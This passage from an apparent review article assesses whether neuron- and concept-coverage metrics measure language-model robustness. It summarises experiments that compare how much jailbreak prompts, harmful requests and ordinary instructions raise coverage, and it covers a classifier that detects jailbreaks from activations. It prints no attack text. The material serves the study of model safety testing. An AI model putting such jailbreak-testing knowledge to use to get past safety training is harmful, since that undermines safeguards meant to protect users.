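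The guided search already led six to two in the first round, before coverage had affected any choices. That part of the lead must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. The gap grew afterwards, so guidance may still have helped, but Zhou and colleagues tested only one model and describe the experiment as a preliminary exploration.

### Unusual prompts and unsafe answers

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts affect coverage. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary questions and instructions, then added 500 prompts that were all paraphrases of the ordinary ones, all undisguised harmful requests, or all jailbreak prompts. The table shows the relative rise in NC.

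| Model | Layers | Paraphrases | Harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Attention | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| OPT-125M | Feed-forward | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attention | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Feed-forward | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-12B | Attention | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Pythia-12B | Feed-forward | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
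| Gemma-2-27B-it | Attention | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Feed-forward | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

In the attention layers of every model, jailbreak prompts raised NC the most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that NC and top-k neuron coverage work relatively well, and that attention layers are more useful than feed-forward ones. In Llama-2's feed-forward layers, however, plainly harmful requests raised NC as much as jailbreak prompts did, even though models with safety training usually refuse such requests.

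Jailbreak prompts also raised coverage in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, even though these models had no safety training to get around. As Zhou and colleagues point out, these prompts often use unusual templates and instructions, which alone may raise coverage in any model.

The measurement also can't show whether an attack worked, because it uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. If one model refused all 500 jailbreak prompts and another complied with all of them, coverage could still rise by the same amount in both. When Zhou and colleagues measured activations after further tokens, the difference between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases mostly shrank.

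Wei and colleagues reversed the experiment, starting with harmful prompts and adding equal numbers of other prompts. If coverage measured danger, ordinary instructions should have raised it least. The table shows the average relative rise in the five older metrics and in the six that Wei and colleagues propose. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | Older metrics, SorryBench | Older metrics, ORBench | New metrics, SorryBench | New metrics, ORBench |
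|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Ordinary instructions raised the older metrics two to three times as much as successful jailbreak prompts did. Averaged over the three models, all five metrics showed this pattern on both collections. The unusual prompts here were the ordinary instructions, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment they were the jailbreak prompts, so both results make sense if coverage responds to how much the added prompts differ from those already in the set.

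Coverage can mislead a tester who uses it to choose prompts. Wei and colleagues built pools in which half of the prompts were paraphrases or ordinary instructions, so random selection would give about 50% useful prompts. Using the older metrics to select half of each pool gave only 25% useful prompts on SorryBench and 38% on ORBench.

Activations can still help to detect attacks. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each block, using 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 jailbreak prompts. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models and six collections of prompts. But this figure measures how well the classifier, which was trained on known attacks, detects jailbreaks, not how robust the language model is. The classifier also wrongly flagged between 4.5% and 17.9% of harmless questions from TruthfulQA, depending on the model, probably because they differed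 from the ordinary prompts in its training data.

### Covering concepts instead of neurons

Wei and colleagues also define their own metrics, which leave out most of what happens inside the model. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and find the 64 directions along which the activations in its middle layers vary most. They then measure how far each test prompt moves the activations along these directions and apply rules similar to those of NC, KMNC and top-k coverage. As the table shows, ordinary instructions hardly raise these metrics.

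Coverage depends heavily on the choice of those 100 prompts. When Wei and colleagues chose prompts about only two kinds of harm, test prompts about other harms had 25% lower coverage on average than test prompts about those two. This is useful if the 100 prompts include every relevant harm, but test prompts about a harm they omit may add little coverage.

The new metrics can also reward harmless prompts. One of them counts pairs of directions that a prompt activates together. On one model, the prompt that raised this count most was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions, which form 276 pairs. A developer could raise the count without finding any unsafe answers.

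Another option is to count features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses coverage of these features to generate varied training data, so it doesn't test whether coverage measures robustness. Feature coverage also depends on sample size. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), at most 16,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several autoencoders for the first layer, though coverage was lower in deeper layers. The paper counts a feature only if at least 20 prompts activate it, which is stricter than counting it after a single activation.

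### Larger and closed models

The models in these studies are small and old by 2026 standards. The largest model that Ren and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters and came out in 2023. They also cut texts off after 128 or 256 tokens. Wei and colleagues used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and say that much larger ones remain an open question. The largest model in the four main studies is Gemma-2-27B-it, which Zhou and colleagues used in their 2024 paper.

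Ren and colleagues report similar results for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 and LLaMA (7 billion). This is reassuring, but the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It also provides little evidence about models that work through long documents or use tools.

Storage and computing time are also obstacles. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts. They ruled out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because finding each neuron's range over all of a language model's training data would take too long. A sample of the training data makes the calculation practical, but an activation outside the sample's range may have occurred many times in training.

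Outsiders can't calculate any of these metrics for models that companies offer only through an app or API, because they can't see the activations. They can still send prompts and count how many attacks succeed, but they can't check the developer's published coverage figures.
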